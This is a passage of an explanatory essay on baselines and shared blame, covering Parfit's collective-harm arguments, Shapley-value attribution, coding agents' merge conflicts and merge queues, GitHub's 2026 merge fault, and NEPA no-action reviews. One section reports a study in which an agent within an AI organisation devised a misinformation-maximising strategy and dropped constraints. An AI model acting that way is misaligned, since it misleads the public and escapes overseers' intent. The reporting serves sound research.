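This test is harder to apply to the ten systems. The level is 40 if they all pump, and each one that waits adds 3 units, so the town's option survives if any nine of them wait. There are therefore ten smallest groups, and every system can point to one that leaves it out. Parfit faced the same difficulty with an example of a rescue where five people stand on a platform and four would have been enough. His answer depends on what people have reason to believe. Someone who knows that enough others are taking part has no reason to join them, but someone who doesn't know this should take part. So the tenth system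 could pump if it knew the other nine would wait, but without that knowledge all ten should wait.

Parfit himself made the most direct objection to the test. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he withdrew it and argued that we never need to appeal to what groups do. A shooter who doesn't know about the other has every reason to think that the shot will kill, and that is enough to make it wrong. If the two agreed beforehand, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing. If they didn't agree, but there is even a slight chance that one will hold fire, the other cannot make things worse by also holding fire and might save a life.

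Parfit added that the appeal to groups relies on the approach it was meant to replace, because deciding who belongs to a group may require knowing whose acts have real effects. He still thought the appeal useful as a reminder, since a driver with a faulty exhaust may not take the harm seriously until they think about what all such drivers do to a city.

The argument about slight chances is particularly useful in the tank example. If A thinks there is a 5% chance that B will wait, A's waiting saves 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 units on average. If waiting has no downside, A's excuse works only if A is certain that B will drain the tank. A predicted baseline that records only the most likely outcome would leave out that 5% chance and give A an excuse that its own evidence doesn't support.

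Other philosophers have defended the 1984 view or looked for a third one. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, argues that accepting the 1984 view does not mean that merely taking part in something can make an act wrong. *Overdetermination and Obligation*, a book chapter, instead locates the wrong in the intentions of the people who act. In his draft, Parfit also turns to motives when each shooter is completely certain of the other. Applying this approach to AI systems would require a way to establish why a system opened the valve.

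### Two forecasts that are both correct

Parfit's argument is simplest when waiting loses nothing, but waiting usually loses something. Suppose a full tank is worth 10 to the district, and each owner can use only 3 units before the rest is wasted. The district gets 6 units of use if both systems drain the tank and 3 if only one does. Both systems try to do what is best for the district.

| Value to the district | B waits | B drains |
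|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10 | 3 |
| A drains | 3 | 6 |

If A expects B to wait, it should wait, because 10 is more than 3. If it expects B to drain, it should drain, because 6 is more than 3. The same holds for B. So if each forecasts that the other will wait, both wait, and if each forecasts that the other will drain, both drain. The forecasts are correct in either case, so nobody can choose between the two outcomes by comparing forecast accuracy, although draining leaves the district 4 units worse off.

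The same problem arises more generally when forecasts influence what they predict. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) notes that a forecaster may be able to bring about any of several outcomes, so different predictions may be equally correct. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives simple examples in which predictions match the outcomes perfectly while the situation settles into a poor equilibrium.

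The forecasts may also never settle. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved that several predictors of one outcome can become unstable and even chaotic if they revise their predictions too sharply. A simple cycle can arise here if the tank refills every week and each system expects the other to repeat its last action. If A waits and B drains in the first week, A drains and B waits in the second, and they swap again in the third. Every forecast is wrong, and the district gets 3 every week.

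So the choice has to depend on something other than accuracy. Parfit's draft discusses a table with the same structure, from the philosopher Donald Regan. Regan objected that two people can each do what is best given what the other does, as a theory may require, and still get only the second-best outcome. Parfit replied that each should expect the other to aim for the best outcome because it stands out, just as most people call heads in a coin toss.

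In the tank example, A doesn't even need to be confident of this. If p is now the chance that B waits, waiting is better for A whenever

10p + 3(1 − p) > 3p + 6(1 − p)

which means whenever p is above 0.3. The weakness is that evidence can push p below that level. Parfit imagines a joker who credibly tells each person that the other will choose the worse option, so that both do. A forged message could do the same to A and B, and so could an honest record of past draining.

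More practically, Parfit's book suggests that someone who did the best they could given what others did may still have failed if they could have persuaded the group to do something better. For A, that would mean proposing a joint baseline in which both systems wait, and doing so before either starts to forecast the other.

### Dividing up a joint effect

If the tank is already empty, the council may want to know how much each system contributed. Measuring this by imagining one system removed at a time gives odd answers. The tank would still be empty if only A or only B were removed, so their contributions add up to zero. The laser would miss if either X or Y were removed, so each gets full credit and the total is 200%.

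The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides an outcome into shares that always add up to the total. Each party's share is the average change in the outcome when that party is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parties one at a time. In the tank example, whichever system is added first does all the damage, while in the laser example, whichever is added second completes the aim. Each system is first in half the orders and second in the other half, so each gets a 50% share in both examples. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the same method to trace the failures of language-model agents, and assigns half the responsibility to each of two steps that cause a failure only together.

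The result depends on the baseline. In the original reservoir, the farmers draw 30 units, A draws 10 and B draws 20 before the ruling, and the town loses its option if the level falls below 65. The next table shows whose draw takes the level below 65 in each order of arrival. In the middle column, the level starts at 100 and everything the farmers draw counts. In the right-hand column, the farmers' legal quota of 20 units is part of the status quo, so the level starts at 80 and only the 10 units they draw above the quota count.

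| Order of arrival | All of the farmers' water counts | Only water above their quota counts |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers, A, B | A | A |
| Farmers, B, A | B | B |
| A, farmers, B | Farmers | Farmers |
| A, B, farmers | Farmers | B |
| B, farmers, A | Farmers | B |
| B, A, farmers | Farmers | B |

In the middle column, the farmers bear two thirds of the responsibility, and A and B bear a sixth each. In the right-hand column, B bears two thirds, and the farmers and A bear a sixth each. If all the farmers' pumping counts as part of the status quo, as it does in a predicted baseline, A and B bear half each and the farmers bear none. The physical facts are the same in all three cases. The method divides the effect fairly once somebody has specified the status quo, but it can't be used to determine what the status quo is.

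Equal shares can also hide how an effect came about. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for keeping evidence about groups of AI agents, therefore compares how much harm would be removed by taking out all the agents with how much would be removed by taking them out one at a time. A score near 1 means that no single agent was decisive, as with the tank. A score of 0 or below means that each agent could have prevented the result alone, as with the laser. The comparison is meant to catch anyone who spreads a harmful act over several redundant agents so that each one looks innocent.

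Shares of this kind are a poor guide to what to do next. In another of Parfit's rescues, four people must work together to save a hundred lives, but any of them could leave and save fifty alone. Each person's share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, so someone who wanted the largest share would leave, and fifty more people would die. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines agents that weigh the responsibility they may incur alongside their rewards when they choose a strategy, and such agents could make the same mistake.

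### Robots that share one penalty

Rustagi and Saisubramanian judged the Shapley value too slow to compute for fleets of several hundred robots, because it considers every combination of them. In their method, each robot first plans its task without considering side effects. After the central monitor divides the joint penalty, each robot plans again and reduces its share only where the task allows.

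To divide the penalty, the monitor gives each robot a provisional score

½ × (R_max + ε + R − R_i)

where R is the current joint penalty, R_i is the lowest joint penalty that robot i could have achieved by itself, R_max is the largest penalty possible, and ε is a tiny number that prevents a division by zero. It then scales the scores so that they add up to R. To find R_i, it changes only features that matter for the side effect, such as the size of the shelf a robot is carrying. Changing the robot's position as well would blur the comparison.

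In the tank example, the penalty is 10, which is also the maximum, and the formula assigns 5 each to A and B. Neither could have reduced the penalty alone, but R_max keeps their scores above zero, so neither is excused by the other's actions. The drawback is that a third robot whose choices made no difference would get the same score, and each of the three would then receive a penalty of 3.33. The Shapley value would assign that third robot nothing.

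The simulations covered underwater robots that can damage coral when several carry chemical samples past it, kitchen robots that handle food near rubbish bins, and warehouse robots that block narrow corridors. Each setting had five layouts. Each additional robot added less to the penalty, since an eleventh robot in a corridor makes little difference once ten are blocking it. With 25 robots, replanning for only some of them, starting with those assigned the most blame, was enough to reduce the side effects. In comparisons across fleet sizes, half the robots replanned, and the method and its variants produced smaller penalties than the alternatives. For 100 robots, the basic version took 4 minutes in the underwater setting, 12.4 in the warehouse and 205.1 in the kitchen.

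Rustagi and Saisubramanian also ran a test with two real robots, on a map where they could not avoid every side effect.

| Method | Average side-effect encounters |
|---|---|
| Robots ignore side effects | 40.33% |
| Each robot's penalty depends on the difference it makes alone | 38.86% |
| Each robot weighs its own reward against the others' | 46.83% |
| Their method, extended to situations it has not yet met | 10.33% |

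Penalising each robot for its separate difference barely helped, as one would expect from the tank case, although the test was small, with only two robots. The bigger obstacle for waiting systems is still the need for a monitor, because nobody holds that role over both A and B when they have different owners.

### Effects that pass through other agents

A and B affect the tank directly, but an AI can also change things through how other agents respond. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports that when several agents divide a task, each considers only its own part, and constraints not written into that part tend to be lost. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent in charge of the ranking engine to approve it. The study concludes that individually aligned agents do not automatically form an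 aligned organisation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cautions that such research has not established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

Such interactions also matter when developers train one AI to direct others. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Liu and Xiong, 2026) studies a coordinator that decides which agent to call and which earlier outputs that agent may read. Calling an extra agent early and letting a later agent read its work help only when done together. Standard training evaluates each decision as if the others stayed fixed, so it misses this joint benefit, much as X and Y each miss the effect of the complete aim. Liu and Xiong proved that ignoring interactions can lose half of the possible improvement. When they removed the interaction term from their method, accuracy fell by 7 to 17 percentage points on two programming benchmarks.

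*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of an action's effect passes through other agents. In its main example, a simulated patient with sepsis fails to recover under the care of a clinician and an AI adviser. If the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10 and given a different treatment, the chance of success would have been 82%.

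To divide that effect, they keep the original treatment at step 10 but let the clinician and the AI act afterwards as they would have after the new one. This alone raises the chance of success to about 37.4%, so 45.6% of the effect passes through the two agents' later decisions. The other 54.4% comes from the change in the patient's condition. They then use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part between the clinician and the AI. Across 8,728 alternative actions in failed treatments, the sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%.

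Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using this division to assign blame. A clinician should know how a treatment affects the patient but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will react to it, and without the AI's part, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame. The same reasoning applies to the notice that A sends to the farmers. All 20 extra units of water that they draw after reading it result from their decisions, so A could escape blame only if nobody could expect it to foresee their reaction. That would be hard to argue, because A's predicted baseline already depends on forecasting what the farmers will do.

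## Coding agents whose changes are waiting to be merged

Software teams deal with a version of the reservoir problem every day. They keep a program's source code in a repository, which stores every version of every file. The version everyone treats as current is called the main branch. To change the program, a programmer copies the main branch, edits the copy and saves each batch of edits as a commit. The programmer then opens a pull request, which is a request for the people in charge of the repository to accept the edits. If they approve the edits after reviewing them and the automated tests pass, the edits are added to the main branch, which is called merging. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit code on their own, follow the same procedure.

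While a coding agent's pull request waits for a decision, others keep changing the main branch. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in 2,807 repositories and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as at least one other pull request from an agent. By the time someone decides whether to merge a pull request, the main branch may be quite different from the copy the agent worked on.

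### How a merge base shows who changed what

Git is the most widely used system for keeping such records. Its documentation defines the merge base of two versions as their best common ancestor, which is usually the last version they shared. A three-way merge compares both versions with that base.

Suppose a file sets, in different places, how long a program waits for a reply and how many times it retries. An agent copies the file and raises the waiting time from 30 seconds to 60. While its pull request is open, a colleague raises the number of retries from 3 to 5, and that change reaches the main branch first.

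| Version | Waiting time | Retries |
|---|---|---|
| Merge base | 30 | 3 |
| Agent's copy | 60 | 3 |
| Main branch now | 30 | 5 |
| Merged result | 60 | 5 |

Where only one side differs from the base, Git uses that side's version. Where both sides differ from the base and from each other, Git reports a conflict that somebody has to resolve.

Programmers use the merge base, which is a frozen baseline, to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's, and then keep both. Without it, the agent would see only that its copy and the main branch differ in two settings. If it made the main branch match its copy, it would set the retries back to 3 and undo its colleague's work, much as the gridworld agent took the sushi off the belt. So a frozen baseline doesn't have to cause interference, as long as the agent uses it only to work out what it changed itself, and not to return the code to that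 baseline.

Git can merge two changes without reporting a conflict and still produce a broken program. Xu and colleagues distinguish textual conflicts, which Git can detect, from build and semantic conflicts, which it can't. In a build conflict, one change gives a function an extra required input while another adds a call to the old form of the function, so the combined program doesn't compile. In a semantic conflict, the program compiles, but the two changes rely on contradictory assumptions about how it behaves. Each change may have passed all its tests, because those tests ran on a copy that lacked the other change.

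### Testing against changes that have not landed yet

*Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) reports how often pending changes to the same logical parts of the code conflicted at Uber. A conflict counted as real when a change passed on its own but failed when combined with the others. The chance of a real conflict was 5% with two such changes pending and 40% with 16. Frequent copying from the main branch helped only somewhat, since changes based on a version one to ten hours old still had a 10–20% chance of breaking the main branch. In one week, the main branch of Uber's iPhone code worked only 52% of the time.

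The simplest solution is to test changes one at a time, each against the current main branch. No forecast is needed, because nothing else can be merged during the test. But if 1,000 changes arrive in a day and each takes 30 minutes to test, the last one waits more than 20 days.

A merge queue speeds up merging by testing each change against the main branch combined with the changes ahead of it in the queue. *Managing a merge queue*, a guide from the code-hosting service GitHub, describes a queue that builds one temporary copy of the main branch with the first pull request and another with both the first and the second. The queue tests both copies at the same time. If both pass, the second copy becomes the main branch.

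This baseline is predicted, but it avoids the circle in which A forecasts B while B forecasts A. Each change's baseline includes only the changes ahead of it, so the first needs no forecast of the others. The baselines are also consistent with each other, since a single course of events can satisfy them all. This is the remedy Jiang and Naumov proposed for the two factories, with the order of arrival deciding who must take account of whom. Some competition authorities have used a similar first-come rule for rival mergers.

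GitHub's queue assumes that everything ahead will land. Uber's system, SubmitQueue, instead estimates how likely each possible future is. Suppose three changes are waiting, and the first two have independent chances of 0.9 and 0.8 of landing. The third then has four possible baselines:

- the main branch with both earlier changes, with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- with only the first, 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
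- with only the second, 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- with neither, 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

SubmitQueue could run a test for every future, but n changes would need up to 2ⁿ − 1 test runs, of which only n would ever matter. So it ranks the runs by

value of a test run = benefit of its result × probability that anyone will need that result

Uber set the benefit to 1 for every run, although Ananthanarayanan and colleagues note that a company could give security patches a higher value. The next table applies the formula to the three changes.

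| Changes included in the test run | When its result matters | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | Always | 1.00 |
| First and second | First lands | 0.90 |
| Second | First fails | 0.10 |
| First, second and third | Both land | 0.72 |
| First and third | First lands, second fails | 0.18 |
| Second and third | First fails, second lands | 0.08 |
| Third | Both fail | 0.02 |

The probabilities add up to 3 because exactly three of the seven results will matter. If Uber has machines for four runs, SubmitQueue picks those with probabilities of 1.00, 0.90, 0.72 and 0.18. Nine times out of ten, these runs include a test of the third change against its actual baseline.

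The example assumes that the first two changes don't affect each other. If there is a 5% chance that the second would pass alone but fail in combination with the first, its chance of being merged after the first drops from 0.80 to 0.75. The most likely baseline for the third change, which includes both earlier changes, then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, and the probability of a baseline with only the first change rises to 0.225.

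### What happens when the forecast fails

If the first change lands and the second fails, SubmitQueue already has a result for the third, because it tested the third together with the first alone. If the first change fails, the results for the other two can't be used, because all four runs included the first. SubmitQueue then stops any runs still going, tests the second change without the first, and tests the third against whichever baselines remain possible. In this example, it has to start again on the third change 10% of the time. A queue that tested each change only together with everything ahead of it would have to do so 28% of the time.

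GitHub's queue handles a failure in a similar way. If the first pull request fails, the queue removes it, rebuilds the second one's copy without it and repeats the tests. A user can also move a pull request to the top. The queue then rebuilds every copy behind it to include that pull request and restarts their tests.

SubmitQueue uses forecasts to choose which tests to run early, but it merges a change only after the change has passed a test against the baseline that actually came about. A wrong forecast therefore wastes computing time but doesn't put a faulty change into the main branch. If a system rechecks the baseline just before acting, an error in its forecast causes a delay rather than a wrong action.

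SubmitQueue also avoids the problem with averaging that Krakovna and colleagues found in the clumsy visitor case. A main branch cannot contain 90% of one change and 80% of another, so SubmitQueue keeps the four possible baselines separate and discards three once it is known which of the two changes were merged.

Uber makes its forecasts with a statistical model that was trained on past changes and predicts outcomes with 97% accuracy. It uses the size of a change, the tests it has already passed and who wrote it. The author's name was a strong predictor, since some developers test more carefully and some work on more fragile code. The model also updates its estimates as test runs finish. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues found that the number of earlier successful runs was among the best signs that a change would be merged.

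In a test that replayed nine months of Uber's changes at 500 an hour, using 500 machines, SubmitQueue's median wait was 1.26 times that of an imaginary system with perfect foresight. The wait was 8.8 times as long as the perfect system's when the queue assumed that every change would succeed, 9 times as long when it tested all possible outcomes without estimating their odds, and about 80 times as long when it tested conflicting changes one at a time. More machines didn't help the queue that assumed success, because a single failure cancels the work on every change behind it.

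### Whose changes belong in the baseline

Most code changes in a large company are unrelated, so a change to a help file needn't wait for a new feature in a phone app. SubmitQueue therefore determines which parts of the program each change affects, including parts that depend on the edited files. A change's baseline includes a pending change ahead of it only if both affect the same parts. If the second and third changes in the example both conflict with the first but not with each other, the number of possible test runs falls from seven to five.

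Two changes can conflict even when their lists of affected parts don't overlap. In an example from Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, one change edits part X, and another makes part Z depend on X for the first time. With both changes merged, Z behaves in a way neither author saw. SubmitQueue catches this by checking how the changes alter the links between parts. Similarly, a new pipe to the reservoir from a neighbouring lake would make pumping at the lake relevant to the council's decision, even though nobody had pumped from the reservoir.

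Working code has an objective test for relevance, but the order of the queue is a convention. SubmitQueue keeps to the order of submission, so a small fix can wait a long time behind a huge reorganisation of the code. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues wanted to add reordering, and expected to have to balance speed against fairness.

Merge order also gives people a reason to hurry. Some older tools warn programmers that a colleague is editing the same code, and Ananthanarayanan and colleagues cite research in which such warnings led people to rush their changes in, so that the colleague would have to adapt to code that was already merged. A queue cannot remove the advantage of merging first, but it ensures that rushed changes pass the same tests as everyone else's.

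### When the merge base is wrong

For several hours on 23 April 2026, a fault caused GitHub's merge queue to measure changes from the wrong baseline, so it silently removed work that other people had already merged.

The fault affected pull requests that went through the queue in groups and used squash merging, which combines a pull request's commits into one. GitHub's programmers had written new code to calculate the merge base, intended for a feature they had not yet released. According to GitHub, quoted in The Stack (2026), the switch meant to keep this code inactive didn't cover every case. The queue then started from the wrong reference point, and the second pull request in a group could undo the first.

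The file with two settings shows how a wrong base can do this. Suppose the colleague's change has just landed, and the system mistakenly uses the resulting main branch, with 5 retries, as the merge base. The agent started before that change, so its copy still has 3 retries. Comparing both versions with the wrong base makes it look as if the agent lowered the retries from 5 to 3 and the main branch changed nothing. Because only one side appears to have changed, Git reports no conflict and produces a file with a waiting time of 60 and 3 retries.

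In *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026), its customer log during the fault, GitHub warned that merges between 16:05 and 20:43 UTC might be wrong. That is more than four and a half hours, though The Stack gives the duration as 3.5 hours. GitHub opened its investigation at 19:50, after customers had begun to complain. Its automated monitoring checked whether the service was running, and it was running normally.

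GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, initially said that 2,804 pull requests were affected, about 0.07% of the more than 4 million merged that day. GitHub (2026) later counted 2,092 pull requests and 658 repositories, and explained that its first assessment had been deliberately cautious. Gergely reports in *AI load breaks GitHub* that an engineer at Modal, one of the affected companies, objected that the comparison with 4 million merges made a broken promise to customers look small.

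No commits disappeared from Git's records, so customers could recover everything. But the main branches were wrong, and GitHub could not safely repair all of them automatically. Teams had to search their histories, reverse the faulty merges and restore the missing commits one by one. This kind of repair takes longer the later someone notices the problem, because newer work may have been built on the faulty version.

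Nobody has attributed the fault to AI agents, although GitHub was under pressure from them at the time. GitHub reports that agents' use of the service had accelerated sharply since December 2025, and that it had raised its planned increase in capacity from tenfold to thirtyfold. The fault matters here because a correct procedure did damage when it started from the wrong baseline. The developers who opened the second pull requests had done nothing wrong, but the record showed them deleting their colleagues' work.

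GitHub promised to add tests that inspect the contents of merged code. An AI that has waited to act would benefit from the same kind of check. After acting, it could compare what changed with what it meant to change, and treat any unintended change as an error even if every step appeared to succeed.

### How often agents' changes conflict

Xu and colleagues took two pull requests by coding agents that had been open at the same time in each of 747 repositories and tried to merge them. Of the 716 pairs that gave a result, textual conflicts occurred in 19.8% of those written by the same kind of agent and 41.7% of those written by different kinds. These figures leave out build and semantic conflicts, so the true conflict rates are probably higher.

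In 26.8% of the reported conflicts, one agent had edited a file that the other had deleted. In another 15.1%, both had created the same file with different contents. Xu and colleagues also cite a study in which 27.67% of agents' pull requests conflicted with the branches they were meant to join.

The gap between 19.8% and 41.7% may not come from pairing agents from different companies. A later paper by the same three researchers, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), compared both kinds of pair within the same 60 repositories and found rates of 28.3% and 43.3%. With so few repositories, that difference could be due to chance, and the researchers no longer claim that mixing agents causes more conflicts.

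Of the 167 conflicts in the sample, 79 (47.3%) involved two pull requests that had no edited file in common. This can happen because edits and merges are measured from different baselines. Suppose one agent copied the main branch in January and another copied it in March. Each agent's edits are listed relative to its own copy, but a merge compares both branches with their common ancestor, the January version. The March agent's side of the merge therefore includes everything other people changed between January and March, and the January agent's edits can conflict with those changes even though the March agent didn't make them.

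Subramanian and colleagues tested this explanation by rebuilding both sets of edits on the common ancestor. This worked for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 merged cleanly. The other 31 could not be rebuilt, mostly because the edits no longer fitted the older code, so the test doesn't settle those cases. The researchers had expected the result from the way Git works, and some of the pull requests might have conflicted with the main branch anyway. Still, it shows how two agents can each describe their own edits accurately and fail to foresee a conflict, because they describe them relative to different versions of the code. A language model given only the lists of edited files caught 92% of the conflicts where the lists overlapped, but just 2 of the 79 where they didn't.

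### Warnings compared with a plan

If agents can't foresee conflicts from what they know, someone could warn them or plan their work in advance. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) compared the two approaches using a benchmark called NP-Bench. In one condition, the agents worked without coordination. In another, a monitor watched their edits and warned an agent when a teammate changed something relevant to it. In the third, a planner gave each agent its instructions before work began.

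The planner starts from a list of the files each task will change and the interfaces it relies on, such as the names and formats of data that one part of a program sends to another. It assigns separate files to agents working at the same time. If one task changes an interface that another uses, the planner schedules the first to merge earlier and tells the second agent to write for the new version, which doesn't exist yet. Every agent then works from the same account of what the others will do, which gives them a joint baseline before anyone has to forecast anything.

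Muku first ran nine scenarios in a simulation, where scripts made the edits and Git did real merges. A scenario succeeded if everything merged without conflict and the combined program passed a final check. Muku then gave real agents a task in which one agent changes an invoice amount from dollars to cents and renames it, while another writes code that adds up invoices.

| | No coordination | Warnings | Plan |
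|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted scenarios that succeeded | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Merge conflicts in those scenarios | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Invoice task, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Invoice task, GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Invoice task, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

In the scripted scenarios, warnings prevented conflicts when one task followed another, because the second agent still had time to adapt. They failed when agents worked at the same time, because the warning arrived after the conflicting edit had been made. When up to 32 scripted agents rewrote one file at once, warnings prevented no conflicts and the plan prevented all of them.

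In the invoice task, the two files merged with no textual conflict, but without the plan, the second agent used the old name and unit, so the total was wrong. The agents knew from the warning that something might change, but still wrote for the old version. More capable models would not have solved this, because nothing in their copy of the code showed what the new version would look like.

The comparison somewhat favors the plan. The warnings were deliberately vague, whereas the plan spelled out the new format, so a detailed warning might have done better even if it came late. Muku also supplied the lists of affected files by hand and has not built a way to derive them from a task description. A planner with wrong lists would not offer the same protection. The agents did follow the plan in a separate test with five runs, where none edited a file that the plan had put off limits.

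### A light gate compared with a strict queue

Subramanian and colleagues asked how much waiting such coordination requires and how often merges fail when two pull requests edit the same source files. They replayed 5,936 merges from such pairs, all of which had eventually been merged, and found textual conflicts in 1,252 (21.1%). This rate doesn't apply to pull requests in general, because they selected pairs with a file in common.

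In a sample of 162 of these conflicts, they checked the repository's main branch after both pull requests had been merged. Where they could locate the disputed passage, it exactly matched the later pull request's version 49.6% of the time and the earlier one's 28.4% of the time. In 23.8% of cases, it matched neither version nor a simple combination of the two. A rule about who goes first can therefore decide who has to adapt, but it isn't a reliable way to decide what the code should be.

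The scheduling test replayed the history of 97 repositories with 19,397 pull requests. A strict queue let agents start work only one at a time. A light gate delayed an agent only if a model predicted its changes would touch the same files as work already under way. The model used information available when the pull request opened, such as its title and description. The results are medians across the repositories.

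| Schedule | File overlaps avoided | Extra time to finish all the work |
|---|---|---|
| Strict queue | 100% | 167.3% |
| Light gate | 91.7% | 65.0% |
| Gate with perfect foresight | 100% | 33.4% |

The light gate avoided most overlaps with well under half the delay, although its forecasts were mediocre. Given one pair that would overlap and one that wouldn't, the model ranked them correctly about 66% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. This suggests that a waiting AI can use a rough forecast to decide when to hold back, as long as the decision to go ahead is based on something more reliable.

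The replay is limited because it assumes that agents would have done the same work in the same time if delayed, and because it counts shared files, many of which would have merged without trouble. Subramanian and colleagues also point out that trying a merge takes a median of 0.02 seconds. They recommend checking every pair when checks are that fast, and using forecasts only to order slower checks, such as full test runs.

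### Why code is an easy case

Agents that share a repository have one commit history, which records each commit's author and the version it started from. If two agents disagree about the status quo, they can check the history. A and B would need meters and a log they both trusted before they could do the same, because a falling water level doesn't show who has been pumping.

However, the record covers only what people put into it. Muku gave agents a repository with two interchangeable login systems, where the team had approved one but had not noted this in the code. In five runs each with a strong and a weak model, agents without access to earlier decisions chose the wrong system every time, while agents that could look up those decisions never chose it. An AI that waits for a decision can still act against it later if nobody records the decision where the AI will find it.

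Code can also be copied and tested as often as necessary. SubmitQueue can test several possible futures at once, each on its own copy of the program, and discard those that don't come about. The gridworld experimenters had the same advantage when they reran an episode with an idle agent. A council cannot run its district four times to see which water policy works with which level of pumping. Even for code, tests catch only the problems that somebody thought to test for, which is why Uber's performance problem and the wrong invoice totals could occur in code that had passed its tests.

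Most mistakes in a repository are reversible because the old versions remain. After GitHub's fault, for example, customers could restore their code, though some spent days doing it. But reverting a commit doesn't undo what the faulty version has already done outside the repository, such as sending a payment.

Even in software, keeping a consistent shared state among several agents is an open challenge, according to *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through code.

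Two other features of a merge queue would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. At Uber, reviewers approve a change before it enters the queue, so the remaining uncertainty is whether tests will pass. SubmitQueue doesn't have to predict people's decisions, and a pull request that still awaits approval isn't included in anyone's baseline. By contrast, an AI waiting for the council may have to plan around decisions that other people haven't made yet.

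The queue also works only for changes that go through it. On GitHub, an administrator can require this for the main branch, and GitHub then blocks changes made any other way. Systems A and B could operate under a similar rule if their owners agreed, but the farmers have their own pumps and can switch them on without anyone's approval.

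## Environmental review: what others would do if a permit were refused

Government agencies that issue permits have much the same problem as the owners of A and B. They can refuse an applicant, but they can't stop everyone else from acting. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to address this in writing. Before an agency makes a major decision, such as leasing land to a mining company, it has to study the decision's environmental effects. If those effects could be significant, the agency publishes a draft environmental impact statement, collects comments, issues a final version and explains its choice in a record of decision. It may still choose a harmful option, as long as it discloses the harm and gives rational reasons.

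The statement includes a no-action alternative, in which the agency turns the proposal down, as the baseline for all the other options. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that advises agencies on NEPA, gives "no action" two meanings in its guidance, *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981). For something already under way, such as the management of public land, it means carrying on as before. The Council thought a baseline with no management at all would be "a useless academic exercise", much as Shah saw no sense in comparing drivers with a world in which they had all passed out. For a new project, no action means the project doesn't go ahead.

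The Council added that if a refusal would predictably lead others to act, the agency should include those actions in the no-action alternative. For example, if refusing to allow a railroad to a facility would lead to a new road and more trucks, the agency should compare the railroad with the road and trucks, not with the land as it is now. This baseline is what the agency predicts would happen, whether or not it should. The Council wanted agencies to describe the no-action alternative even when a court or Congress had ordered them to act, so that readers could see how large the effects of the other options were.

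The same instruction gives an agency a convenient argument for approving a project. The agency can say that approval adds no harm because somebody else would do the damage anyway. Two federal appeals courts have examined that argument closely.

### Coal that other mines would supposedly have dug

The first case is the Tenth Circuit's *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) had approved four coal leases in Wyoming beside two large mines, Black Thunder and North Antelope Rochelle. Together the mines produced 230 million tons a year, about a fifth of the country's coal. Without new leases, they would close once they had mined the coal they had already leased. The new tracts held about 2 billion tons, enough to keep Black Thunder open for roughly four more years and North Antelope Rochelle for nine. Burning the coal would release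 about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, or about 6% of US emissions in 2008.

BLM nevertheless concluded that refusing the leases would not appreciably change emissions. It expected the population and the demand for electricity to grow, and coal to remain the largest source of power. It reasoned that power stations would burn the same amount of coal either way, because many other mines could supply it. This assumption is called perfect substitution, and E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal* describes it as a recurring argument from federal agencies.

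WildEarth Guardians, an environmental group, had objected to BLM's draft, arguing that other mines would struggle to replace so much coal at the same price, so cleaner sources of electricity would become more competitive. Neither the group nor BLM supplied data. The Tenth Circuit found that BLM had not shown how much coal the other mines had, how fast they could extract it or how their prices compared. The judges added that the assumption would have been irrational even with more data, because BLM itself had written that replacement coal would cost more, and people generally buy less of something when its price goes up.

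A report that BLM relied on made the same point. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, had forecast that in 2030 the country would use 16% less coal if the delivered price were 52% higher than in the main forecast, and 7% more if the price were 29% lower.

In the high-cost forecast, each 1% rise in price goes with about a 0.3% fall in coal consumption. For a rough estimate, suppose that losing the two mines would raise the average price by 10%. Consumption would fall by about 3%, or 35 million tons out of a national total of 1,160 million. Other mines would replace 195 million of the missing 230 million tons, or 85%, and power stations would not burn the remaining 35 million. That would avoid about 58 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, minus any emissions from replacement fuels. On these numbers, BLM would have been wrong to say that its decision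 made no difference, even though other mines would have replaced most of the coal.

In court, BLM conceded that a higher price might reduce demand for coal, but argued that the growing need for electricity would outweigh this. The judges found no sign that BLM had weighed the two effects when it made the decision. BLM was also comparing future demand with past demand, when it should have compared future demand with and without the permit. If demand grows by 100 million tons whatever BLM does, a refusal still leaves 35 million tons unburned.

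Wyoming, which supported the leases, made a better argument that the replacement coal would come from the same region at the same low cost, so the price would hardly move. But BLM had never made this argument in its review, which cited mines outside the region, and the judges assessed the reasons BLM gave at the time.

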